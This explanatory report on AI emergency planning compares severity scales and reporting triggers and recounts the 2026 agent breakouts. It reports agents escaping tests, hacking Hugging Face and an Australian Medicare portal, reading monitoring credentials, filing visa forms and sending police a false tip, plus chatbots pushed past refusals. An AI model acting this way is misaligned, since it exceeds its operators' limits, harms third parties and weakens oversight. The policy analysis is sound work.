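# Planning for AI emergencies: severity thresholds, rapid assessment councils and who responds

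## What an AI incident is and how governments respond to emergencies

Planning for AI emergencies means deciding in advance what a government will do when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes serious harm or comes close to it. Planners have to settle how officials will grade the event, when a company must report it to them, which experts they will call, who gives the orders, how to stop the harm and who investigates afterwards. Nuclear power, aviation, public health and cybersecurity have had such plans for decades, but those for AI are new and mostly unfinished. Pressure to finish them grew in 2026, when several AI agents (AI systems that use software tools and networks to carry out tasks by themselves) got out of their test environments and acted on other people's computers. The agents belonged to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI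 models.

### Incidents, near misses, emergencies and crises

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse causes harm or breaks the limits its operator set. Examples include a chatbot encouraging a user to hurt himself, even if it breaks no written rule, and an agent leaving its test environment without damaging anything.

Specialists classify these events differently, and the category tends to determine which office responds. At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, proposed separating attacks on AI, such as stealing a model or corrupting its training data, from "AI-induced incidents", in which the use or malfunction of an AI system causes the damage (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). McGregor, in slides on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events,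 divides them into accidents, misuse and security incidents. He notes that these groups can overlap. If someone gets a company's model to answer a request it should refuse, the misuse is also a security incident.

A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. For example, an agent tries to reach the open internet and a filter blocks it. Nobody is harmed, but the operator learns that only one filter prevented access.

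Most incidents never become emergencies. An emergency is an incident that is causing harm or is about to, and that the people who normally handle such incidents cannot stop in time by their normal means. A crisis is an emergency that threatens something a society cannot do without, such as its power supply or a working government, so that national leaders must make decisions before they have the facts. The boundaries between these terms are loose. US agencies published formal definitions of an AI incident and a near miss in October 2026, but the document, discussed below, does not define "emergency" or "crisis".

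### Severity levels, reporting triggers and activation thresholds

A severity level is a grade on a fixed scale that shows how serious an incident is. *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, by Matthews, describes the six-level scale that the US government already uses for cyberattacks. A level 0 (white) incident is unconfirmed or insignificant, a level 1 (green) incident is unlikely to have wider consequences, and a level 2 (yellow) incident could have them. At level 3 (orange), officials expect a measurable effect on national security, public safety or the economy, and at level 4 (red) they expect a significant one. A level 5 (black) incident is an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives.

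A reporting trigger is the condition that obliges a company to tell a government about an incident. An activation threshold is the severity level or condition at which a government starts an emergency response or convenes experts. People often confuse the three ideas, so an invented example may help. Suppose a country borrows the cyber scale, requires developers to report any entry by their agents into another organisation's computers, and opens an emergency response at level 3. A developer there is testing an agent, and several things go wrong over the course of a week.

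| Day | What people know | Severity level | Must the developer report? | Does the government activate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The agent tries to reach the internet and a filter blocks it | 0 (a near miss) | No | No |
| Tuesday | The agent gets past the filter and logs in to a water company's billing system | 1 | Yes | No |
| Thursday | Engineers find that the agent has changed pump settings, and a city may lose its supply | 3 | Yes, and it already has | Yes |

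The government hears about the problem two days before it has to act, because the reporting rule depends on what the agent did and the activation rule depends on the consequences. If the country had tied both rules to level 3, officials would not have learned of the agent until Thursday, when the pumps were already affected. The reporting rule is a pre-harm trigger, which applies as soon as someone sees a dangerous event and before anyone has confirmed harm.

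Many early reports will concern minor events, and the rest will contain little information. In its workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, advised against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Its members have a stake in this because they would have to meet those deadlines, but the problem is real. In the example, the developer could not have said on Tuesday whether the agent had touched the pumps.

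Wednesday would be the hardest day for the government, because officials would have a report of a minor intrusion at a water company, no proof of danger, and no one present who knows how this agent behaves. For such cases, some planners want a rapid assessment council, a group of experts whom a government names in advance and convenes within hours or days of a threshold being crossed. The council would assess the incident and advise the decision-makers.

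### When nothing has happened yet

All the thresholds in the water company example are incident thresholds, because they depend on something happening. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, whether or not anyone has used it that way.

In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help to plan terrorist attacks. According to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), all four refused at first, then within 12 hours produced information on targets, locations, equipment and methods. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the GAO had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its safeguards. No attack took place, so the test crossed no incident threshold. Whether the chatbots crossed a capability threshold depends on a further measurement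 of how much they add to what a determined person could find without them.

The two kinds of threshold also call for different work. After an incident, responders have logs to examine, a victim to help and little time. When tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, there is no obvious moment to start responding, and the natural remedies are to restrict access to the model or delay its release. The Frontier Model Forum's slides put "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks, under information sharing, a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments. In the slides, incident reporting means a formal notice to an authority after a qualifying event. A government that followed this division and relied on incident reports alone might receive no formal notice of a dangerous model until after an incident.

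### The AI system as source and as target

Existing cybersecurity teams will be able to handle many AI incidents, because AI agents run on computers and break into them. Some incidents, though, fall outside these teams' mandate.

US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or of an information system, or that violates law, security policies or acceptable-use policies. In October 2026 NIST and two security agencies introduced another term, "control incident". NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines this, in essence, as an incident in which an AI agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that break its operator's limits. The AI system is therefore the source of the incident, rather than the target as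 an information system is in a cybersecurity incident.

A single event can be both, as when an agent breaks into a stranger's server on its own initiative. But NIST also lists control incidents with no break-in, such as an agent moving physical machinery without authorisation, contacting outside parties or carrying out financial transactions. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a real case in which a model that Anthropic was testing had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. Between May and August 2026 it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems.

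That is clearly a control incident and only doubtfully a cybersecurity incident. A lawyer might argue that it is both, since the statutory definition covers violations of law and of acceptable-use policies, but a government should not want its response to wait until that argument is settled.

The new definition of a control incident covers only uninstructed actions. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them (prompt injection), NIST counts the resulting actions as instructed, so they are not a control incident. A co-founder of the security firm Mitiga objects to this in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He counts roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party, and complains that the guidance addresses developers and leaves victims to fend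 for themselves.

The objection seems weak on prompt injection. Raunak and Cihon list prompt injection among attacks on AI systems, so the cybersecurity rules already cover incidents of that kind. He has a better case on the victims, because the State Department was not training or testing an agent when the applications arrived, and the document is mainly for organisations that train or test agents.

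Cybersecurity specialists at NIST have also noticed that AI incidents don't always fit existing guidance. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) notes that AI can be the victim of an incident, a deceiver (writing more convincing fraudulent emails, for example) or a force-multiplier that runs an attacker's whole campaign. He excludes the deceiver role from the working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident. NIST has so far responded with a road map. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency may divide its core guidance into a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

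### The response cycle

Responders work through much the same stages in any incident. NIST groups its ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test agents into five such stages.

1. **Prepare.** Before anything goes wrong, the company limits what its agents can reach, writes down how it will score severity, and rehearses.
2. **Detect.** It watches the agents and their network traffic for unexpected activity, with monitors that the agents cannot tamper with.
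3. **Respond.** It preserves the evidence and stops the activity. Planners call the stopping part containment: the steps that keep an incident from spreading or continuing.
4. **Recover.** It rebuilds from clean copies and checks that the repaired controls would have caught the incident, and only then lets the agents run again.
5. **Report.** It tells the organisations affected, the government and, where appropriate, the public.

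Reporting is the last stage, but it should begin before the others are finished. National Law Review's legal summary of the practices describes reporting as running through the whole cycle. In the water company example, a developer that rebuilt its systems before reporting would have left the pumps at risk in the meantime.

Most AI incident response practice comes from cybersecurity. NIST's standard guide has gone through several versions since 2004, and many organisations still follow the older sequence of steps. The template in the City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, for instance, has five stages: preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and post-incident activity. The current edition of the NIST guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), treats incident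 response as part of an organisation's everyday management of cyber risk.

It is unclear whether a cycle built for ordinary software suits AI agents. A NIST workshop report, quoted by MeriTalk, says the traditional cycles "may fracture or be incomplete". Participants also warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. If they are right, more of the response has to be set up in the preparation stage, as automatic shutdowns that need no human approval.

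Governments go through the same stages as companies but have different tasks. They prepare by writing the severity scale, the triggers and the list of experts. They detect incidents mostly through reports, because the company holds the logs. They respond by activating the plan, deciding which agency leads, and ordering or requesting containment. After recovery, they investigate.

### The American agencies, and the plan they do not have

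Much of the recent activity is American and involves the same few bodies. Several have "super intelligence" (SI) in their names because the US executive branch has used that as its official term for AI of any kind since 29 September 2026.

- **NIST**, part of the Department of Commerce, writes technical standards and guidance, most of it voluntary.
- **CAISSI**, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is NIST's AI centre and tests frontier models. Documents from before the change of vocabulary call it CAISI.
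- **CISA**, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps to protect civilian networks and infrastructure and receives reports of cyber incidents.
- **NSA**, the National Security Agency, is the signals intelligence agency, and its Super Intelligence Security Center helped to write the October practices.
- **The Super Intelligence Force** is a White House task force that President Trump created on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI.

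The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, argues on its website that these efforts are incomplete. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that require AI incident reports, but reporting an incident does not ensure a response to it, and the organisation found no federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The Forum, an industry group, similarly warns against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond.

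The page is undated, so the claim needs checking against later events. It also covers only capabilities, not incidents. The United States does have one relevant plan for incidents, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016. Matthews reports that CISA issued a draft update in December 2024 and closed the public consultation in February 2025. The plan could plausibly cover an AI agent loose in a water company's computers, but it fits the case of the visa forms badly and hardly fits a chatbot that gives terrorists useful advice.

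Newer federal work has not closed the gap. The October practices explain how companies should notify the government but do not specify which agency would then take charge. The NIST road map sets no deadlines, according to MeriTalk. Officials were still designing both incident reporting and the response by industry and government on 17 October, when Clayton named them as a central priority for his task force, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

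The task force then met, on 3 December, the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are due to have an external auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum internal controls and a first board review by 31 January 2027, but it mentions no federal response plan.

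The Future Society's finding still appeared to hold in early December 2026, both for capabilities and for incidents outside cybersecurity. A classified plan could exist without appearing in the public record. If the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days run from its creation, its recommendations are due on 1 February 2027.

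## How the AI agent breakouts of 2026 were reported and handled

Governments mostly learned of the AI agent breakouts of 2026 from companies, sometimes months late, and then had to work out who should deal with them. Three cases have a fairly full public record. OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government health portal. Anthropic's models got into three organisations' systems during tests, while others filed the 20 US visa applications already described. Nobody had told the agents to do any of this, so all three cases fit NIST's idea of a control incident.

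### Hugging Face, July

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents were trying to solve the test and inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions. They reached the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected login credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the trouble, though GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

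Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that around 26 May an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, after an internal software server went down, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, and on 6 July they told its supplier, JFrog, about the flaw. The tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight the agents were on the internet again.

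A pre-harm trigger could have covered each of these events, since the agents were already breaking their operator's limits. A government with such a trigger might have heard from OpenAI up to 46 days before the attack, but it might not have recognized the significance of the report. OpenAI's own heads of incident response had the logs and, by the company's account, did not understand in early July what the messages between agents meant.

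Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, states that the company had detected the attack "earlier this week", that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out from start to finish, and that the company did not know which model the system used. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

Its engineers had more than 17,000 logged actions to analyse. They first tried commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because a defender's questions about an attack look much like an attacker's. They completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. The company now advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it. The same filters would presumably block government investigators too.

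OpenAI found out indirectly what had happened. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, its monitoring tool raised an alert about a different attack, in which agents in a test were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the test five and a half hours after the alert. By then the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

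On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on a third company's platform. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, counts roughly ten days from the intrusion to the confirmation, or nine by OpenAI's own dates. The alert that started the investigation was unrelated to Hugging Face, so OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection if the agents had left its own systems alone on 19 July.

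Shutting down the models took several more days. By 23 July staff reported closing all work involving that family of research models. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main one, and on 29 July it shut down another version it had missed. It also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the request covered only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions lawyers, outside security experts, JFrog and Hugging Face, but no government agency. The company may have told one without writing about it.

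### The Medicare portal, June to September

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's universal health insurance programme, Medicare, had a public website with statistics on health spending and drug subsidies. In an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and then turned to the Medicare site. It got around the site's refusals, opened public and non-public files, and wrote a small test file to the server. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the defence minister said the site held no individual claims, bank details or medical histories.

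Press reports give different dates for the Medicare portal breach. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* gives 18 June, and KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July. The best evidence is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released to parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to put the breach between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so the July date looks like a mistake.

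After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Its security team had a written record of the Medicare breach by 12 August, but the company didn't tell anybody in Australia for another 29 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

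The notice arrived by email at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, at an address where members of the public send Services Australia security tips. Staff first saw it in their daily inbox check at 2.12 p.m. the next day, a Friday. On Monday they began testing whether the flaw was real. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed it, and the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. This is probably why some reports say the government heard in mid-September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out nine days after the email.

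The word "vulnerability" may have caused some of that delay. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia to report a "security vulnerability", and the agency's head of information security passed on a warning about "a potential vulnerability". An agency can reasonably take a few days to check a weakness that somebody could use, but an agent had already used this one, as OpenAI explained further down in the same email. Services Australia seems to have handled the intrusion as a bug report because the email came to its address for bug reports.

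OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. Gallagher said that until then the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had done. Two days later, Australian time, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Government staff had worried that the company would announce it first.

### Anthropic's tests, April to October

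Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own tests in July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and released the first results on 30 July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that three Claude models had between them broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. A later search found a fourth organisation, according to Jagran's *AI ने सुरक्षा सीमाएं लांघीं*.

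Anthropic then widened the search to milder cases, including tests in which it had deliberately given models internet access. The visa forms belong to this group. The State Department counted 19 forms in August and one in May. Hoefer and HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* place both months in 2026, but PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), an article on an opinion site, places the August forms in 2025. Anthropic told the department about the forms on 8 October 2026.

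The same group includes a false tip to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July a Claude model under test came across a web page asking for information about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up claim that someone who fitted a description had been near the scene. A spam filter caught the message before detectives saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

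The police then publicly criticised the company for the delay, and 24h's *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn* says Anthropic published its report on the new cases only hours later, on 9 October. It is hard to tell whether the criticism hurried the report, since Anthropic had already told the police and the State Department. Anthropic did not name the affected agencies. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* attributes this to the wishes of those affected, while 24h says the concern was exposing weak points in their websites. The public knows about the visa forms and the murder tip because the State Department and the Philadelphia police identified themselves.

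### How long each step took

The table counts days from the start of each event. A dash marks a step for which the accounts above give no date.

| Incident and start | Developer finds its agents did it | Developer tells the victim | A government hears | The public hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11 July | 9 | 9 | 5 at most, from Hugging Face | 5 (the attack), 10 (whose agents) |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | 54 at most | 83 | 83, and 84 until anyone read the email | 97 |
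| Anthropic, three organisations, from April | – | – | – | 91 to 120 for the earliest test |
| Visa form, May 2026 | – | 130 to 160 | the same | 131 to 161 |
| Visa forms, August 2026 (August 2025) | – | 38 to 68 (403 to 433) | the same | 39 to 69 (404 to 434) |
| Philadelphia police tip, 18 July | 72 | 81 | 81 | 83 |

Albanese's dates for Medicare, 18 June and 10 September, are 84 days apart, but one is an American date and the other an Australian one. Measured in a single time zone, the email took 83 days to arrive, and an official first looked at it on the 84th day.

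The Hugging Face incident came to light quickly because the victim noticed it. In the Medicare, visa and Philadelphia cases, the victims either noticed nothing or couldn't connect what they noticed to an AI company, so reporting and response had to wait until the developers read their own records. Both developers started looking in earnest only after the July attack. The long delays may therefore partly reflect a one-time backlog of tests the companies had never checked, and incidents that start now could surface faster.

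The table may also make the companies look better than they should, because it contains only events that somebody found and chose to disclose. The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June* carries a Reuters report that OpenAI had found some of its incidents late and had decided not to disclose others.

The delay has two parts, the time from the event until the developer finds out and the time from then until it tells somebody. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the link, but took at least 29 days to tell Australia. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can shorten only the second part. If OpenAI had been under a three-day deadline from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, still 57 days after the breach. Shortening the 54 days before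 12 August would take a duty to monitor agents while they run.

### What the governments did, and under what authority

The American response in July began as an ordinary hacking case, when Hugging Face reported to law enforcement that an unknown attacker had hacked it. The link to OpenAI came out because the two companies compared credentials. Neither describes a government office that took part or could have put them in touch. If Hugging Face had not announced the attack, OpenAI would have had less reason to suspect a connection.

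Australia owned the affected system, so it needed no special power over AI to protect it. It closed the portal, began moving the data to a better-protected government platform and brought in the Signals Directorate for forensic work. Officials also investigated whether the agent had contacted three other health and crime-statistics websites. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said those contacts appeared "entirely normal".

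The government had much less power over OpenAI. Albanese called both the delay and the use of a generic email address unacceptable, but the official statements cite no rule that required faster or better notice. Officials depended on OpenAI to explain the flaw and to brief them. The strongest law available was the criminal law on computer intrusion, and ministers asked whether the company had broken it. Jose and Thomas quote Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who thinks policymakers should consider enforcing such laws before they write new ones. That could be difficult because OpenAI says its models took actions it did not intend, and hacking laws usually require that a person meant to break in.

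Australia had to improvise the rest of its response. After the breach, it created a task force to urgently review how the government handles AI-related cyber incidents. The wider inquiry also had to establish why Australian agencies had missed the breach and whether the law was adequate. The most direct channel to the company was a call between the prime minister and its chief executive, an unusual step for an event that Marles described as "relatively minor". Such senior people were probably involved more because this was the first known case of its kind in Australia and the victim was the government than because of the damage. Information Age expects the episode to help the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

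Anthropic published its report on a Friday in October, when the US Super Intelligence Force was five days old. The force issued a statement the same day about the "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", according to The Insider. It said companies must disclose such incidents at once, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the statement read. PJ Media points out that it named no penalty for a company that stays silent. The force's task is to make recommendations, so a binding order would seem to need some other legal basis, and the reports of the statement mention none.

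The force also passed on Anthropic's assurance that the activity had stopped, though it had little way of checking. The State Department could count the forms once it knew to look for them, but only Anthropic's logs could show what else its agents had submitted, and to whom.

Outsiders sometimes found incidents that neither side had reported. OpenAI had said earlier that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of American agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The Insider reported that Transluce, a research laboratory, also recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the Department of Education's website by agents that seemed to be linked to OpenAI.

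Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour. OpenAI is writing a protocol with severity levels that will determine when staff must escalate an agent's misbehaviour, and it will also specify who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. Under OpenAI's published outline, which does not mention governments, these decision-makers would coordinate notices to affected parties "where appropriate".

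## Building a severity scale

OpenAI is writing severity levels for its own agents, and other developers may write different ones. A government that wants to compare incidents across companies needs one scale for all of them. A 2025 report for the policy research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues), found that developers' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation. It also found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident, in which people fail to constrain an autonomous AI system, should trigger an emergency response.

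Planners can borrow much from existing severity scales. Nuclear regulators have graded events since 1990, the US government has graded cyberattacks since 2016, and China has had severity levels for AI incidents since 2025.

### The nuclear event scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from 0 to 7. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990 to communicate the safety significance of events, according to the IAEA's *国际核和放射事件分级表* (2008), the Chinese edition of the user manual. Level 0 events have no safety significance, levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below, so the scale can cover events from a worker's slightly excessive dose to the Chernobyl accident.

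Officials grade an event on harm to people and the environment, loss of radiation barriers and control inside the plant, and failures of "defence in depth", the layers of equipment and procedure that should prevent an accident. The event takes the highest of the three grades. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States released little radiation, but about half the reactor core melted, so it counts as level 5. A 1989 fire at Vandellòs in Spain released no radiation, but it destroyed so much safety equipment that the plant had almost nothing left to prevent an accident. It counts as level 3, the highest grade possible for failures of defence in depth alone. INES therefore includes near misses but always ranks them below accidents.

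The Fukushima accident of 2011 shows how much an initial severity rating can change. On 12 March, the day after the tsunami, Japan's nuclear regulator gave the accident a provisional level 4. It raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April, a nominal thousandfold increase in severity in a month. The accident got worse after 12 March, but most of the radioactive material had escaped well before the last change. The regulator was waiting for an estimate of the total release, which came to about 370,000 terabecquerels, far above the threshold for level 7. It had also been rating the damaged reactors separately, at level 5 each, and in April it treated them as one event.

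An AI scale will have the same counting problem. Anthropic's 20 visa forms could count as one incident or 20, and that choice could change the grade.

By the evening of 12 March, with the Fukushima accident still rated level 4, the Japanese government had ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. Its emergency decisions did not depend on the INES grade, and would have been delayed by weeks if they had. The final grade was level 7, the same as Chernobyl's, and many people concluded that the two accidents were equal, although the regulator put Fukushima's release at about a tenth of Chernobyl's. The top level of any scale has no upper limit, so events of very different sizes end up in it.

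### Reactor emergency classes

An operator who must decide within minutes whether to raise the alarm needs a different kind of scale. US nuclear plants use four emergency classes, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced after Three Mile Island. Each plant agrees in advance with the NRC on a list of emergency action levels, which are the instrument readings or visible conditions that put the plant into a class. Once operators have a reading that crosses one of these levels, they have 15 minutes to declare the emergency.

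The table gives two of the many conditions that the standard industry guidance lists for each class.

| Class | Electrical power | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | All outside power lost for 15 minutes | Release above twice the permitted limit for an hour |
| Alert | Only one source of power left for 15 minutes | Dose of 10 millirem at the site boundary |
| Site area emergency | All outside and backup power lost for 15 minutes | 100 millirem |
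| General emergency | All power lost and unlikely to return within a few hours | 1,000 millirem |

The operators find the condition on the list and declare the class, without having to know why the power failed or whether the fuel will melt. A general emergency obliges them to recommend protective measures, such as evacuation, to outside authorities. The engineers debated what each reading means years earlier, when they wrote the list.

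A planner could write similar conditions for AI agents based on events that appear in ordinary logs, such as an agent connecting to an address outside its approved list, using a login credential that nobody gave it, or continuing to run after a stop command. With such conditions, OpenAI's responders could have raised the alarm in early July without understanding the agents' messages.

The method works less well for a model's possible capabilities. Somani and colleagues report that there is no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs, so nobody can yet set thresholds for them as engineers did for radiation doses.

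### Cyber severity scales

The US cyber scale runs from 0 to 5, and an incident is officially "significant" from level 3 upwards. At level 3, federal agencies set up coordination groups. Officials rate incidents by likely harm, including harm to public confidence and civil liberties as well as to security and the economy, so an incident can reach level 3 before any damage has happened.

The scale comes with two lists to help officials choose a level. One covers what the attacker has done so far, from preparing an attack to causing an effect. The other covers what the attacker seems to intend, from a nuisance to physical destruction. The second list works poorly for control incidents, because an agent that breaks its limits while trying to pass a test may have no hostile aim to grade.

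Choosing a level still takes a lot of judgement. To make the result more repeatable, the federal cyber centre that later became part of CISA built a scoring system. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* is a public version with made-up settings. Analysts pick an answer in each of several categories, such as the effect on the organisation's work, and the tool combines the weighted answers into one score. Any category without an answer counts as zero, so, according to the page, the score "will not be accurate until selections are made for all options". On the first day of an AI incident, most categories would have no answer, and the score would be low because people knew little.

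China grades cyber incidents with published numbers. Huanqiu (2025), a Chinese news site, carried an official question-and-answer sheet on the rules for reporting cyber incidents, which took effect in November 2025. They set quantitative indicators for four levels. According to Mondaq's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, the criteria for what is apparently the worst level include:

- a critical infrastructure failure of more than six hours;
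- an effect on more than half of a province's people;
- an effect on transport or utilities that reaches more than 10 million people;
- a leak of at least 100 million people's personal data.

Companies must report incidents at the third-worst level, "relatively large", or above. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives a leak affecting more than 1 million people as an example of that level. The data threshold rises a hundredfold from that level to the worst, or about tenfold per level, much like INES.

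Numerical thresholds like these are quick to apply and hard to dispute, but they need adjusting for each country. Ten million people is less than 1% of China's population but more than a third of Australia's. The Chinese drafters partly solved this by adding a threshold based on the share of a province's population.

### China's levels for AI incidents

China also has a severity scale for AI itself. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, adopted an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, after a public consultation in December 2024. Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) says the guide's incident categories follow a 2023 national standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists harmful content,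 data leaks and cyberattacks among the ten categories.

Officials and companies grade severity by business losses, harm to society, and the importance of the affected services and data. The newsletter AI Safety in China lists the four resulting levels.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Especially major | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security |
| 2 | Major | Mass leak of sensitive personal data |
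| 3 | Significant | – |
| 4 | General | – |

China's numbering runs in the opposite direction to INES and the US cyber scale, with level 1 as the most severe. A Chinese and an American official would therefore mean nearly opposite things by a "level 1" incident. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*, providers must report incidents at "Level 3 and above" immediately and less severe ones routinely. "Level 3 and above" presumably means levels 1 to 3.

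The guide divides the response into four phases, and severity matters in at least two of them.

1. **Preparation.** Providers write plans and tailored emergency measures for each category and level of incident. They should also appoint a response team, run drills, and keep a library of risks and forbidden keywords.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** They analyse their data and set up automatic alerts.
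3. **Response.** They assess the incident, activate the plan, investigate, repair and test the service. The level decides how urgently they must report.
4. **Review and improvement.** They evaluate what happened and update the plans.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces this structure to China's general Emergency Response Law, which covers earthquakes and epidemics. The law's last phase is recovery and reconstruction, while the AI guide puts recovery under response and ends with the review.

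A planner elsewhere could copy the link between the levels and the plans, because a provider that has already decided what to do at level 2 doesn't have to work it out during the incident. The categories are a weaker model. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors call China the only country with a national plan for AI crises and urge Australia to follow it. They also warn that cyber arrangements do not suit many AI incidents, but China's AI categories come from a cybersecurity standard and may have some of the same fault.

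Zhang and colleagues say that China's current AI measures mainly address harmful content and security, with less attention to catastrophic risks. The keyword libraries fit that description. It is also unclear whether the guide, which covers generative AI *services*, would apply to an agent that escaped from an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July.

### Degrees of lost control

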